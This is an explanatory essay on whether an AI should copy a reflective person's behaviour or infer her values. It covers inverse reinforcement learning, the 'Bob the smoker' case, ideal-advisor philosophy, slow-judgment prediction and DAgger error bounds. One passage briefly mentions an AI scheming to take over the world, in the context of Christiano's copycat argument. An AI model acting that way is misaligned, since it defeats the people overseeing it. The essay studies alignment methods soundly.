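# Copying a reflective agent's behaviour or learning the values behind it

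## Background: two things to learn from watching someone act

A machine can use recordings of a person's behaviour to learn to act as the person acts, which researchers call imitation learning, or to work out what the person values and act on that, which they call value learning. The two methods may lead to the same conduct while conditions stay familiar, but they lead to different conduct when conditions change or when the person makes mistakes.

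A taxi driver often carries passengers from the station to the hospital. She always goes over the bridge, which takes twelve minutes, rather than around the ring road, which takes twenty. An observer who rides along for a month could learn a *policy*, a rule that gives her action, or the probability of each possible action, in each situation. For example, when she has a hospital fare at the station, she turns left for the bridge. Or he could learn a *reward function*, a rule that scores situations or actions, such as minus one point for every minute on the road. Most of the technical work uses a reward function to represent an agent's values formally. This is a crude representation, since it is far from obvious that what people care about can be expressed as a number.

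If the bridge closes, the rule "turn left for the bridge" is no help, whereas a reward function of minus one per minute still favours the ring road over a long queue at a barrier. However, a month of rides would look the same if the driver took the bridge because she likes the river. Recording only her turns doesn't require guessing her reason, but writing down a reward function does, and the guess may be wrong.

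### The formal setting

Researchers usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). In the definition that Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give, it has five parts:

- S, the set of states: where the taxi is, where the passenger wants to go, how heavy the traffic is.
- A, the set of actions, here the turns the driver can take.
- T(s′ | s, a), the transition function: the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Only the present state and action matter, which is what "Markov" means.
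- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value from a starting state s₀ is the discounted reward that an agent following it can expect to collect:

V^π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

An optimal policy has the highest value from every state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine receives rewards and searches for one by trial and error.

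Between the reward function and the policy stands the *planner*, the process that turns a reward function and beliefs about the world into actions. Schematically:

policy = planner(reward function, beliefs about T)

The textbook planner maximises value exactly. A common softer version is more likely to pick better actions, but sometimes errs. A real taxi driver's planner includes habit, tiredness and out-of-date beliefs about roadworks.

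Imitation learning tries to learn the left-hand side of that line. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats the recordings as labelled examples. The input is the state, and the label is the action taken by the *demonstrator* (the agent whose behaviour the machine observes). The machine fits a policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. It needs no reward function and no model of the roads.

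Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward function on the right, R. The learner has the states, the actions, usually the transition function, and a set of recorded trajectories, and looks for the R that best explains those trajectories. To keep the search manageable, researchers often assume that R is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes, tolls and river views, so the learner only has to find the weights. The Gradient's introduction to the subject, *Learning from humans*, describes one such algorithm, which starts from random weights and computes the policy that would be optimal under them. It then adjusts the weights so that the demonstrator's behaviour scores better than every policy computed so far, and repeats. The algorithm needs some assumption about the planner, and even if that assumption is correct, many reward functions may fit the same behaviour,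 so it is unclear how far anyone can trust the result.

*Transfer* means using what a machine learned in one set of situations in different ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of it. The demonstrator's true reward function stays fixed while the dynamics, meaning the transitions and the starting states, change. The learner plans under the new dynamics with the reward function it recovered, and the resulting policy is scored by the true one. The transfer error is the shortfall from the best achievable score, and the measure is the largest such error across all the dynamics under consideration. This presupposes that the true reward function already covers every situation the learner might encounter, which seems fair for a robot pushing objects of varying weight but is a large assumption for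 a person's values.

The formalism has no term for *reflection*, which means the time, information, advice and trial that go into a choice, and also the reconsideration of one's own aims. A reflective agent is a demonstrator who chooses after much experience and reflection. An MDP can represent some of this, for instance by letting the driver try both roads before the recording starts, but R is fixed from the outset. If the driver decides at fifty that she would rather earn less and see more of the river, she has changed R, and nothing in the definition of an MDP describes how she came to change it.

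### Where the two approaches came from

Engineers worked on inverse optimal control, a forerunner of IRL, as early as 1973, according to *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019). The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in its present form in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), partly as a way of building models of human and animal behaviour. Andrew Ng and Russell supplied the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They proposed using IRL both to teach machines skills from experts and to find out which reward function a natural system optimises. They also identified the method's central difficulty, that any given behaviour is optimal under many reward functions, always including one that gives zero everywhere.

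They argued that this was worth the trouble because a reward function captures a task better than a policy does. They called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable" way to define a task. Arora and Doshi explain the claim about transfer. A slight change in the environment, even in how noisy the transitions are, can make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to repair it, but it leaves the reward function unchanged. The claim about succinctness is weaker. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) treats it as an open question for each task whether the reward or the policy is the shorter description. For a robot that handles objects, the features of a scene that matter to the reward can be hard to extract, and if the robot can predict the right movements directly, it can do the job without knowing the reward.

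Much of the early success of IRL was success at copying. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) used it to learn tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how an expert weighs competing considerations. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known later application, in which researchers inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to train a remotely controlled helicopter. Yet the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital, pointed out that Abbeel and Ng's method directly imitates the expert. It cannot outperform her, it reproduces every quirk of hers that the features capture, and its "reward function" need not be the one that anybody cares about. A system can therefore use a reward function without having learned a person's values.

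Christiano took imitation seriously as an alternative to giving powerful machines goals. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) observed that it was already common, since translation systems copy human translators and object-recognition systems copy human labellers, though few people described the work that way. In *Against mimicry* he considered a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in its place and does that. Its appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not scheme to take over the world unless its user would.

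The title of that post reveals his verdict, which rests on an example about stacking blocks. A person stacks the blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time, and otherwise knocks them over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but can knock them over exactly as the person does. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot therefore imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time, because the person never succeeds slowly. The user, however, wants the slow success. The example does not apply to a machine that can reproduce the person's behaviour, but it shows that "copy the person" is an incomplete instruction for one that cannot.

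### Wanting coffee and fetching it

Interest in IRL as a route to aligned AI, meaning AI that acts on the values of the people it works for, grew out of the simple idea that a robot could watch people, infer their reward function, and act on it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues found two flaws in this idea.

A robot should not adopt a person's reward function as its own. People's behaviour in the morning often shows that they want coffee. A robot that adopted this desire would want coffee itself, whereas a useful robot would fetch some for the person. One way to avoid this is to give the robot a single fixed objective, which is to maximise the *person's* reward. The robot is uncertain what that reward is and learns more about it as it goes.

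The same distinction applies to copying, where it is easier to miss. A machine that perfectly copies someone making her morning coffee pours a cup for itself. Christiano's *Against mimicry* proposes that the person instead operate the machine by remote control, still acting in her own interest, and that the machine learn from her commands. She would steer it to bring her the cup, so a machine that copied her commands would do the same. Copying can thus serve a person without the machine representing what she wants, provided it learns from demonstrations in which she operates the machine.

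The other flaw is that standard IRL assumes the person acts as she would if no robot were watching, which is often a poor way to teach. In a toy example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person can make two items of office supplies, after which a robot can make either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. Left to herself, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. The robot sees only the two staples, infers that she strongly prefers staples, and makes ninety, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot then makes fifty of each, worth 50, so she gains about four.

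In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposed something similar for imitation learning, with the person carrying out the task in whatever way is easiest for the machine to copy. On either approach, a thoughtful demonstrator who knows that a machine is learning from her has reason to behave differently than she would alone, and a learner that ignores this will misinterpret her behaviour.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

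How much of a person's values a machine needs to learn depends on its purpose. Christiano, in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, describes two ends of a spectrum. In *ambitious* value learning, the machine learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough that it could go on pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. Over months or years, it might pursue different projects from hers if those served her deeper aims better. In *narrow* value learning, it learns the subgoals she is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones.

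The ambitious version has to settle questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and then extend the answers to technologies and kinds of creature that nobody has encountered. Christiano doubts that there is always a single thing that a person "wants" in such cases. The narrow version may not be enough, since a sufficiently clever machine could make far better long-term plans than people do, and people will want to use that ability. But he thinks the narrow version can achieve more than it seems to. A person's present subgoals include staying in control of her machines and understanding better what she wants, and a machine could use all its abilities to pursue these. It might also learn enough to help her deliberate, with plenty of time, many advisers and automated tools, and her conclusions could then define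 what she values. She would then answer the hard questions through reflection, instead of the machine having to answer them from her past behaviour.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, uses the same two words differently. In *What is narrow value learning?*, he describes ambitious value learning as looking for the criteria people use to judge situations, so that a machine can apply them to new ones. Narrow value learning produces the behaviour people want within some domain and isn't expected to work outside it. By this definition, a method is narrow because of where it works, regardless of its internal workings. Domains can be very specific, such as learning which food someone likes, or very general, such as helping her achieve her life's goals. A method that behaved well on every possible input would be close to ambitious value learning. Shah adds that one reason ambitious value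 learning is so hard is that people have not yet developed criteria for judging situations they have never seen.

The two definitions classify copying differently. Under Shah's, it is the simplest form of narrow value learning, because it produces the wanted behaviour in the domain of the demonstrations. Its status under Christiano's is less clear, because a cloned policy need not contain any subgoals. A commenter on Shah's post took Christiano's definition to exclude cloning, but Shah was not so sure, because a good enough clone would have to learn the person's subgoals to predict her. He may well be right about very capable systems, but then the values are a by-product of prediction, and nobody has a separate reward function to inspect or plan with. Copying is not ambitious value learning under either definition, unless the demonstrations somehow cover everything.

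### The question in its conditional form

Copying a person's behaviour is not enough if she blunders, because the copy will blunder too, or if the machine must act where she never did. The more interesting question is whether copying is enough when she is reflective and the machine only meets situations like hers. If her choices already incorporate her experience and second thoughts, they contain less error that knowing her values could correct. A reward function's advantage in new situations also doesn't matter if the machine never meets any. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction mathematically: recovering the reward may matter for its own sake when a learner must carry it to a new environment, while imitation in the same environment requires getting the distribution of trajectories right.

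One argument concludes from these two conditions that copying suffices. Even if it is valid, how much it matters in practice depends on whether any machine worth building would meet them. The taxi driver's habits, for example, reliably lead to the hospital only while the bridge is open.

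## The argument that copying a reflective agent is enough

A defence of copying has to explain why the demonstrator's choices are worth copying, and why the machine will never need a choice that she did not make. As a list of premises, it runs:

1. *Reflection.* The more thought, advice and trial go into a choice, the closer it comes to the chooser's values.
2. *Demonstrator.* The demonstrator made her choices in that way.
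3. *Coverage.* The learner will face only situations of the kind in which she chose.
4. *Accuracy.* In those situations, the learner's policy matches hers.

Therefore the learner acts on her values in every situation it meets, although it has no representation of them.

To see how the premises fit together, suppose that her values favour exactly one action in each situation, and write d for the share of situations in which two policies choose different actions. Then

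d(copy, values) ≤ d(copy, demonstrator) + d(demonstrator, values)

because the copy can depart from her values only where it departs from her or she departs from them. Accuracy keeps the term d(copy, demonstrator) small. Reflection and Demonstrator together keep d(demonstrator, values) small. Coverage ensures that the situations in which anyone measured d are the ones the machine will meet. If she goes against her own values in 5% of situations and the copy differs from her in 2%, the copy goes against her values in at most 7%. That figure counts departures without weighing them, so it could mean seven pointless detours in a hundred trips, or six detours and a crash.

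The inequality also exposes a gap in the argument. The premise about reflection is that more thought brings a choice *closer* to the chooser's values, but the conclusion needs her choices to be *close* to them. Someone might think for a month, choose better as a result, and still be far from her values. A defender has to add that the demonstrator reflected enough, and it is unclear how anyone would measure that.

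If Reflection alone fails, the copy reproduces her considered choices, but these are no better a guide to her values than her hasty ones. A value learner would hardly do better, since it also needs evidence about her values, and her considered choices looked like the best evidence available. If Demonstrator alone fails, the copy reproduces her haste, ignorance and bad habits. Value learning could do better here if it had a correct account of her mistakes and could allow for them.

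If only Coverage fails, the machine is like the observer in the taxi on the day the bridge closes, and a reward function should be most useful. If only Accuracy fails, the machine copies her good choices incorrectly, and the obvious remedy is better imitation. So only a failure of Demonstrator or Coverage gives a clear reason to learn values instead.

### Bob the smoker

The idea behind the Reflection premise appears at the end of an essay by Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, on the pitfalls of IRL. They hold that predicting people's actions is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for learning what they value. It isn't necessary because a friend may know that the taxi driver longs to live by the sea without knowing which way she will turn at the next junction.

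Steinhardt and Evans argue that standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can miss a person's true values even with unlimited data from random counterfactual scenarios. They describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everybody, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or thinks he would start again anyway. An observer could explain his behaviour by supposing either that he values smoking or that he doesn't and smokes because he is addicted. Watching him for longer doesn't show which is right, because the hypothesis that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well across a wide range of counterfactual cases.

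An assistant that took Bob to value smoking might offer him cigarettes at odd moments, and one that learned to shop by copying him would buy them every week. Steinhardt and Evans think an assistant that didn't supply cigarettes would not be paternalistic, since it would be acting on Bob's own values. People judge whether Bob values smoking or smokes because he is addicted by drawing on their experience of addiction and their insight into what others care about, which is hard to write down as an assumption in a model. Some would say that Bob does value smoking and falsely believes he doesn't. Answering them requires deciding which of Bob's choices count as evidence of his values.

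Steinhardt and Evans assume that people who think longer about a decision, consult experts or try the options for a while tend to choose more in line with their true values. If that is right, a machine that could predict a person's choices under reflection would have learned enough about her values. They credit the suggestion to various other writers, including Christiano, and add that it remains difficult to turn into tractable algorithms that learn safely. The copying argument requires less, because under Coverage the machine needs to predict her considered choices only in the kinds of situation it will meet.

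Suppose that before he decides, Bob reads the medical figures, talks to people who have quit, and lives for three months without cigarettes. The figures should remove denial as a reason to smoke, and the three months should remove fatalism. He will presumably start again if he values smoking and has a fair chance of staying off if he doesn't, so the two explanations now lead to different predictions.

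A learner will not detect this by itself. Suppose it has Bob's behaviour in a thousand scenarios, of which ten include the three months of preparation. He smokes in all 990 of the others and declines in nine of the ten. The hypothesis that Bob values smoking then predicts 991 of the 1,000 choices correctly, so a learner that scores hypotheses by their accuracy will rate it highly. The ten considered choices matter only if someone has told the learner to give them more weight than the rest. The argument therefore assumes that the choices Bob makes after reflection are the ones to trust, and the data cannot establish that assumption.

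Bob might also think it over, conclude that he would rather not smoke, and light a cigarette anyway. His act then conflicts with his verdict, and the Reflection premise is plausible only for the verdict. Evans's slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, describe an agent that relies on verdicts, taking the action that would receive the highest approval after slow judgment. A machine that copies acts would need demonstrations from settings where Bob's verdict determines what he does, such as when he writes a shopping list at home.

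Bob made all ten of his considered choices after three months without cigarettes, but a machine that helps him has to act on ordinary days. Reflection has changed his situation as well as his choice, so a demonstrator may satisfy the Demonstrator premise in a way that violates Coverage. One solution is to ask Bob, once he has reflected, what he would want the machine to do on an ordinary day and in every other kind of situation it will meet, but this would require a great deal of reflection from anyone.

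### Experience without reflection, and the reverse

A demonstrator can be experienced without being reflective. Experience corrects habits through their results, while reflection involves reconsidering aims. A driver who has made the hospital run four thousand times has learned from her arrival times which lanes clog at half past eight, but she can't learn from them whether she ought to be working nights.

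Suppose a taxi driver with an excellent knowledge of routes took the night shift at twenty-five because it paid more. She has never reconsidered it, though her children have left home and she no longer needs the money. A copy of her would drive superbly, but it would work hours that she might decide she hates if she took a week to think about them. Suppose also that a lawyer spends a year working out what he wants from life. He asks people who know him well, spends some weekends riding along with taxi drivers, and leaves the law to become one. He knows why he chose the job, but he is still bad at it, and in his first week he drives the wrong way up a one-way street. A copy of him would have well-considered aims but would choose terrible routes.

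Bob has smoked for decades, but experience hasn't corrected the habit, because the relief comes within seconds and any illness comes thirty years later. Experience corrects habits best when feedback is quick and frequent, but the results that affect a person's larger aims are often slow and come only once.

The lawyer also violates an assumption behind most IRL. Giles and Chan (2020) point out in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* that standard methods treat the demonstrator's policy as fixed, while people who are new to a task change what they do as they learn. A clone fitted to the lawyer's whole first year would blend his early mistakes with his later corrections.

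Even long experience does not remove some human limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*, which summarises a research grant to Evans, gives the example of route planning, at which people are often worse than Google Maps because they cannot compare as many paths. A perfect copy of the veteran driver would inherit this limit, whereas a machine that had learned that she wanted the quickest route could find a faster one than she would. The project aimed to infer preferences from people who choose imperfectly, and to compare the results with those people's own judgments about what they prefer.

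Experience and reflection are harder to separate in skilled work. In *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, Yuan (2026) proposes a conceptual model in which experts form their values by repeatedly settling conflicts between commitments, such as efficiency and craftsmanship. If so, years of practice shape a person's aims as well as her habits. Yuan also argues that behaviour alone does not reveal an expert's values, just as a month of rides would not reveal why the driver takes the bridge. This is an objection to inferring values from what experts do, but not to copying what they do, as long as Coverage holds.

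The argument works only if the demonstrator has enough experience to choose good means and has reflected enough that those means serve aims she would stand by. Recordings of professionals at work are good evidence of experience, but they usually show little about whether those professionals have reconsidered their aims.

### Ideal advisors

Philosophers have argued about something close to the Reflection premise for much longer than computer scientists have. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. On this test, leaving moral considerations aside, if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them for its own sake, that option is better for her. Later philosophers developed this into full-information accounts, on which a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew what her options were like.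 The motivation is that people's actual desires can rest on ignorance. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, though he would love it.

Peter Railton gave a well-known version in *Moral Realism* (1986), quoted in the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007). He imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of herself and her circumstances, and faultless reasoning about means to ends. He calls this idealised person A+. For Railton, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual position.

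The roundabout wording avoids the conditional fallacy, which here means deciding what is good for someone as she is by looking at what she would want after the imagined change. A+ knows everything and so has no use for a map, but A is lost and needs one.

A machine that copies a reflective person in order to act for someone else can make the same mistake. An investor who has thought about risk for years holds shares in companies she understands. A beginner with the same sum might be better off with a savings account, and she would tell him so. A machine that copies her investments would give him her portfolio, whereas one that copies her advice would give him the savings account. The conclusion of the copying argument is only about her values, so it doesn't apply to his unless the demonstrations include her advice to people in his position.

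Sobel wrote his 2009 article in reply to David Enoch, whose *Why Idealize?* (2005) challenges the move from actual desires to informed ones. Enoch argues that anyone who improves a person's desires before consulting them assumes that there are independent facts about her good for the desires to track. Similarly, people put a fresh battery in a watch because there is a correct time, independent of the watch, which a well-kept watch tracks better. If the time were whatever the watch showed, they would not have this reason to change the battery. On full-information accounts, a person's informed desires are what *make* something good for her, so there are no independent facts about her good for those desires to track.

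Sobel answers that we should inform desires first so that they respond to what the options would really be like. In a careful ice-cream tasting, people cleanse their palates between flavours and the organisers vary the order. The organisers can do this double-blind, with no winner in mind, so they are not rigging the procedure to reach an answer they already believe.

The copying argument hardly depends on which of them is right, because it requires only that considered choices be good *evidence* of a person's values, which they could be on either view. But Sobel's reply helps to say what kind of reflection the demonstrator should have done. The time spent reflecting is a poor measure, because some of it can make a choice worse. The driver learns what she is choosing between if she tries the day shift for a week, but she may end up understanding it less well than before if she spends that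 week listening to the taxi firm's recruiter.

Sobel had earlier rejected this whole approach as unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern reconstructs the argument as a series of dilemmas about an advisor who has to compare whole lives. If she doesn't live the lives, she misses what can only be learned by living them. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, she knows too much to live the later ones as an ordinary person would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her separate judgments may contradict one another.

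Gwern replies that this objection works only if the advisor must never make a mistake, and that one can construct situations in which *any* moral system might err. If the advisor is allowed to err, she may also have incomplete information. The same reply can defend the copying argument, which requires d(demonstrator, values) to be small, but not necessarily zero. Most demonstrations also involve smaller choices than one between lives. The taxi driver, for example, can try both roads in a morning. But the objection is strong again if a machine is to copy people's decisions about whether to have children or leave a religion.

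Connie Rosati raised two more objections, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her article. One is that a person may not care about what her ideal advisor cares about. For example, someone who freely points out her friends' faults may lack empathy. Her ideal advisor would need empathy to understand how her friends feel, and so might want her to stop. But that gives her no reason of her own to listen, just as a man who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of him would like it. The other objection is that the idea of such an advisor may be incoherent. To fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, the advisor would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer either.

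Norlin thinks Rosati has not shown such an advisor to be impossible, and that whether real people would care about their advisor's wishes is an empirical question. He also notes that her arguments apply only to *full* information. Rosati might accept an account in which the advisor knows everything the person is capable of knowing and no more. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) responds to Rosati's related complaint that these accounts have no proper place for a person's ideals about who she wants to become. Beaulieu treats such ideals as part of what motivates the person now.

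A real demonstrator is much more like the limited advisor in Norlin's reply than like A+. She has already reflected, with finite information and her personality intact, and she cares about her own conclusions. Rosati's point about caring doesn't apply while the machine works for her, but it does if the machine copies her on behalf of people who have not reflected and would be unmoved by what she decided. Philosophers have not settled the wider dispute. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's account can hardly achieve all its goals.

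### Whether reflection has somewhere to arrive

So far the discussion has assumed that a person has values for her reflection to approach. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden question this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They criticise the common practice in behavioural welfare economics of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. In their view, this treats a human being as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, and they see no good psychological grounds for believing in that agent.

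Suppose the taxi driver chooses between two equally quick roads by taking whichever one her screen lists first. An economist can correct for the order of the list, but the driver may have no underlying preference between the roads. A copy of her would also take the first road listed. This is harmless unless the owner of a toll road pays to be listed first, in which case the copy would pay the toll without saving any time.

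A defender can reply that the argument requires only that some choices reflect what a person cares about better than others do, not that the person's preferences be complete and consistent. Bob's case suggests that some choices do, since he might stop being indifferent to the medical figures if he read them. This reply seems right, but it limits the argument's scope. Where a person has no preference, "closer to the chooser's values" has no meaning, and the machine copies whatever the person happened to choose.

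A harder case is one in which reflection reaches a conclusion but could equally have reached a different one. Suppose the lawyer had talked to an old partner at his firm before he met any taxi drivers. He might have dropped the idea of driving a taxi within two weeks and stayed at the firm. By the end of the year, he might have been as well informed and as content with his decision as he would have been if he had become a taxi driver. He would endorse his choice in either case. If he had no settled view at the start, it is hard to say which choice came closer to his values.

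A commenter on Gwern's post suggests that an account of a person's good can still hold when well-informed versions of that person recommend different lives. It is reasonable to call those lives incomparable, just as a sensible definition of baldness doesn't classify every head as bald or not bald. On this view, the machine does nothing wrong by copying either man.

The defender could also reword the premise. Instead of claiming that reflection brings choices closer to values that existed all along, she could claim that the demonstrator's choices express the values she had reached by the end, which she endorses. This is easier to believe, but the conclusion shrinks to match. Two equally reflective demonstrators may then yield copies that act differently, and the argument gives no reason to build one and not the other. Nor does learning values instead of copying escape the problem, since the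 value learner must also decide whose reflection to trust and when to treat it as finished. (A copy that continued to reflect would raise the further question of whether it did so as she would have done.)

A demonstrator could test how much this matters in practice by considering the same question on separate occasions, hearing from her advisers in a different order each time. If she always reaches the same conclusion, it at least does not depend on the order of the advice. If her conclusions differ, the machine has a good reason to ask her before it acts.

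### Predicting slow judgments

Someone who accepts all this still needs a large supply of considered judgments about ordinary situations. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, looked for a way to get one using less human time. They thought AI that decides as a human would at every step was promising, but only if it imitates slow, deliberate judgments. These take a long time to collect. Ought, the research organisation that worked with Oxford researchers on the project, mentions five hours of deliberation and research for a single training example on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments*. The team proposed to collect many quick judgments and a few slow ones, and to train a machine to predict the slow ones from both.

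Participants did two tasks. In the Fermi task, named after a style of rough estimation, they judged comparisons such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the political task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. They gave each answer as a probability. On a Fermi question, they had 15 seconds for a quick judgment, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 to reach a slow one. For political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Volunteers made 18,577 judgments on 2,379 Fermi questions and 7,974 judgments on 1,769 political statements.

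The researchers then hid some of the slow judgments and measured how well various methods predicted them. The error is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual probabilities, so lower is better. In the columns marked "3%", the training data kept the slow judgment for only about 3% of person-question pairs.

| Method | Fermi, all slow judgments | Fermi, 3% | Political, all slow judgments | Political, 3% |
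|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Standard collaborative filtering (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Given the true answer, predict the average response | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Given the true answer, predict full confidence in it | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

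Collaborative filtering recommends films to a person based on the ratings of people like her. On the Fermi questions, the regression beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.040 with all the slow judgments in the training data, and by 0.024 with very few of them. This is weaker evidence for relying on quick judgments than it appears, because the participants' quick and slow judgments differed less than Evans and colleagues had hoped, and it is easy to predict a slow judgment from quick ones when the two are nearly alike.

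The regression pooled everybody's answers to a question and ignored both who was answering and what the question said. It therefore could not usefully predict answers to a question nobody had answered, or distinguish one person's considered view from the crowd's. Copying a particular reflective demonstrator requires both abilities. The researchers had expected the neural methods to do well because they model individual people and questions, but these methods barely improved on a constant guess in the Fermi task.

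In the last row of the table, a method that knew the true answers and predicted that people would be certain of them did far worse than guessing 50%. Even after several minutes of thought, and with a search engine available in the political task, people were often still unsure or wrong. A few extra minutes may be too little to count as reflection.

Evans and colleagues acknowledged that their dataset was poorly suited to the test. Many participants answered only a handful of questions, and the researchers could not rule out that the best two-thirds of them were equally skilled. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, so the language models they tried were hard to train without overfitting, or fitting quirks of the data that would not recur. They thought a strong language and reasoning model would help. Such models are now common, so the poor scores from 2018 are a weak guide to what a machine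 could predict today.

Both tasks were also about facts. The researchers began a third task closer to values, asking scientists how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own research, but too few volunteers took part.

Later work on fact-checking pursued a similar idea. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes methods for predicting professional fact-checkers' verdicts from crowd workers' ratings of statements along several dimensions and from records of the workers' behaviour, including their web searches. Combining these kinds of information improved the predictions, even when there were 30 possible verdicts. A professional's verdict is an especially slow judgment, as Evans and colleagues had remarked of their own political data, so this is some evidence that quick judgments can stand in for slow ones. However, the quick and slow judgments came from different people, and the questions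 had factual answers. A closer test of the copying argument would record one person's first and considered answers to questions such as whether to take a job, and then try to predict her considered answers to new questions.

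## How accurate a copy is when situations stay the same

The Accuracy premise requires a policy that matches the demonstrator's in the situations the machine will meet. Behavioural cloning fits a policy π to recorded pairs of a situation s and her action a, in practice by minimising this sum over all the pairs:

L(π) = Σ log( 1 / π(a | s) )

An action that the policy gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the sum a lot. If the driver turned left on nine of ten identical occasions, the sum is smallest when the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.9. After training, the machine observes the situation, draws an action from the policy π, and repeats this with the situation that results.

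Copying behaviour doesn't require anyone to explain what makes the actions good. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is hard to specify but which people can demonstrate. It also warns that a policy with a low error on the recorded demonstrations may still fail when the machine runs it.

### How small errors add up

The recordings contain the situations that the driver's choices led to, but the machine's own choices may lead it elsewhere. Suppose it turns right by mistake at the station and ends up in an industrial estate that the driver has never had a reason to enter. The city and the job are the same, but no recording covers the estate, and the machine may well make another mistake there. The Coverage premise can therefore fail even when nobody moves the machine to a new setting.

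Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a run (and no longer the transition function), and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the rate at which the copy's action differs from the demonstrator's in the situations she visits. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

J(copy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

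The T² appears because an early mistake can make every later step go wrong. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the run, the chance that the copy has gone wrong by step t is at most tε, and each step from then on can incur the maximum loss of 1. Summing tε over T steps gives about T²ε/2. If the mistakes cluster at the start, the total can come close to T²ε.

If a copy errs at one junction in a thousand, the bound on the average number of extra bad junctions in a 100-junction shift is 100² × 0.001 = 10. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a shift is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If the copy also never finds its way back after an error, it is lost at about 4.9 junctions per shift on average. About nine shifts in ten have no errors, and the rest go wrong for about half their length on average. A 99.9% match with the driver's recorded choices can therefore mean that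 almost 5% of junctions go badly.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed to ask the demonstrator about the places where the copy ends up. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works like this:

1. Train a copy on the demonstrator's own runs.
2. Let the copy act, and record the situations it reaches.
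3. Ask the demonstrator what she would do in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the data, train a new copy on everything, and go back to step 2.

After N rounds, the researchers keep the copy that does best in a validation test. In the early rounds the demonstrator can take some of the decisions herself, because a poor copy left alone would spend its time in places that a better one would never visit. The guarantee is

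J(copy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε_N + a constant

where ε_N is the error rate in the situations that the copies themselves reached. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, the constant ignored and an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost over 100 steps is 0.1, compared with 10 for plain cloning.

The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because the two error rates refer to different situations. A rate of 0.001 may be much harder to achieve in the industrial estate than on the way to the hospital. The result also depends on u. If one wrong turn puts the taxi on a motorway with no exit for the rest of the shift, even the driver can't recover, so u is about as large as T and the advantage disappears.

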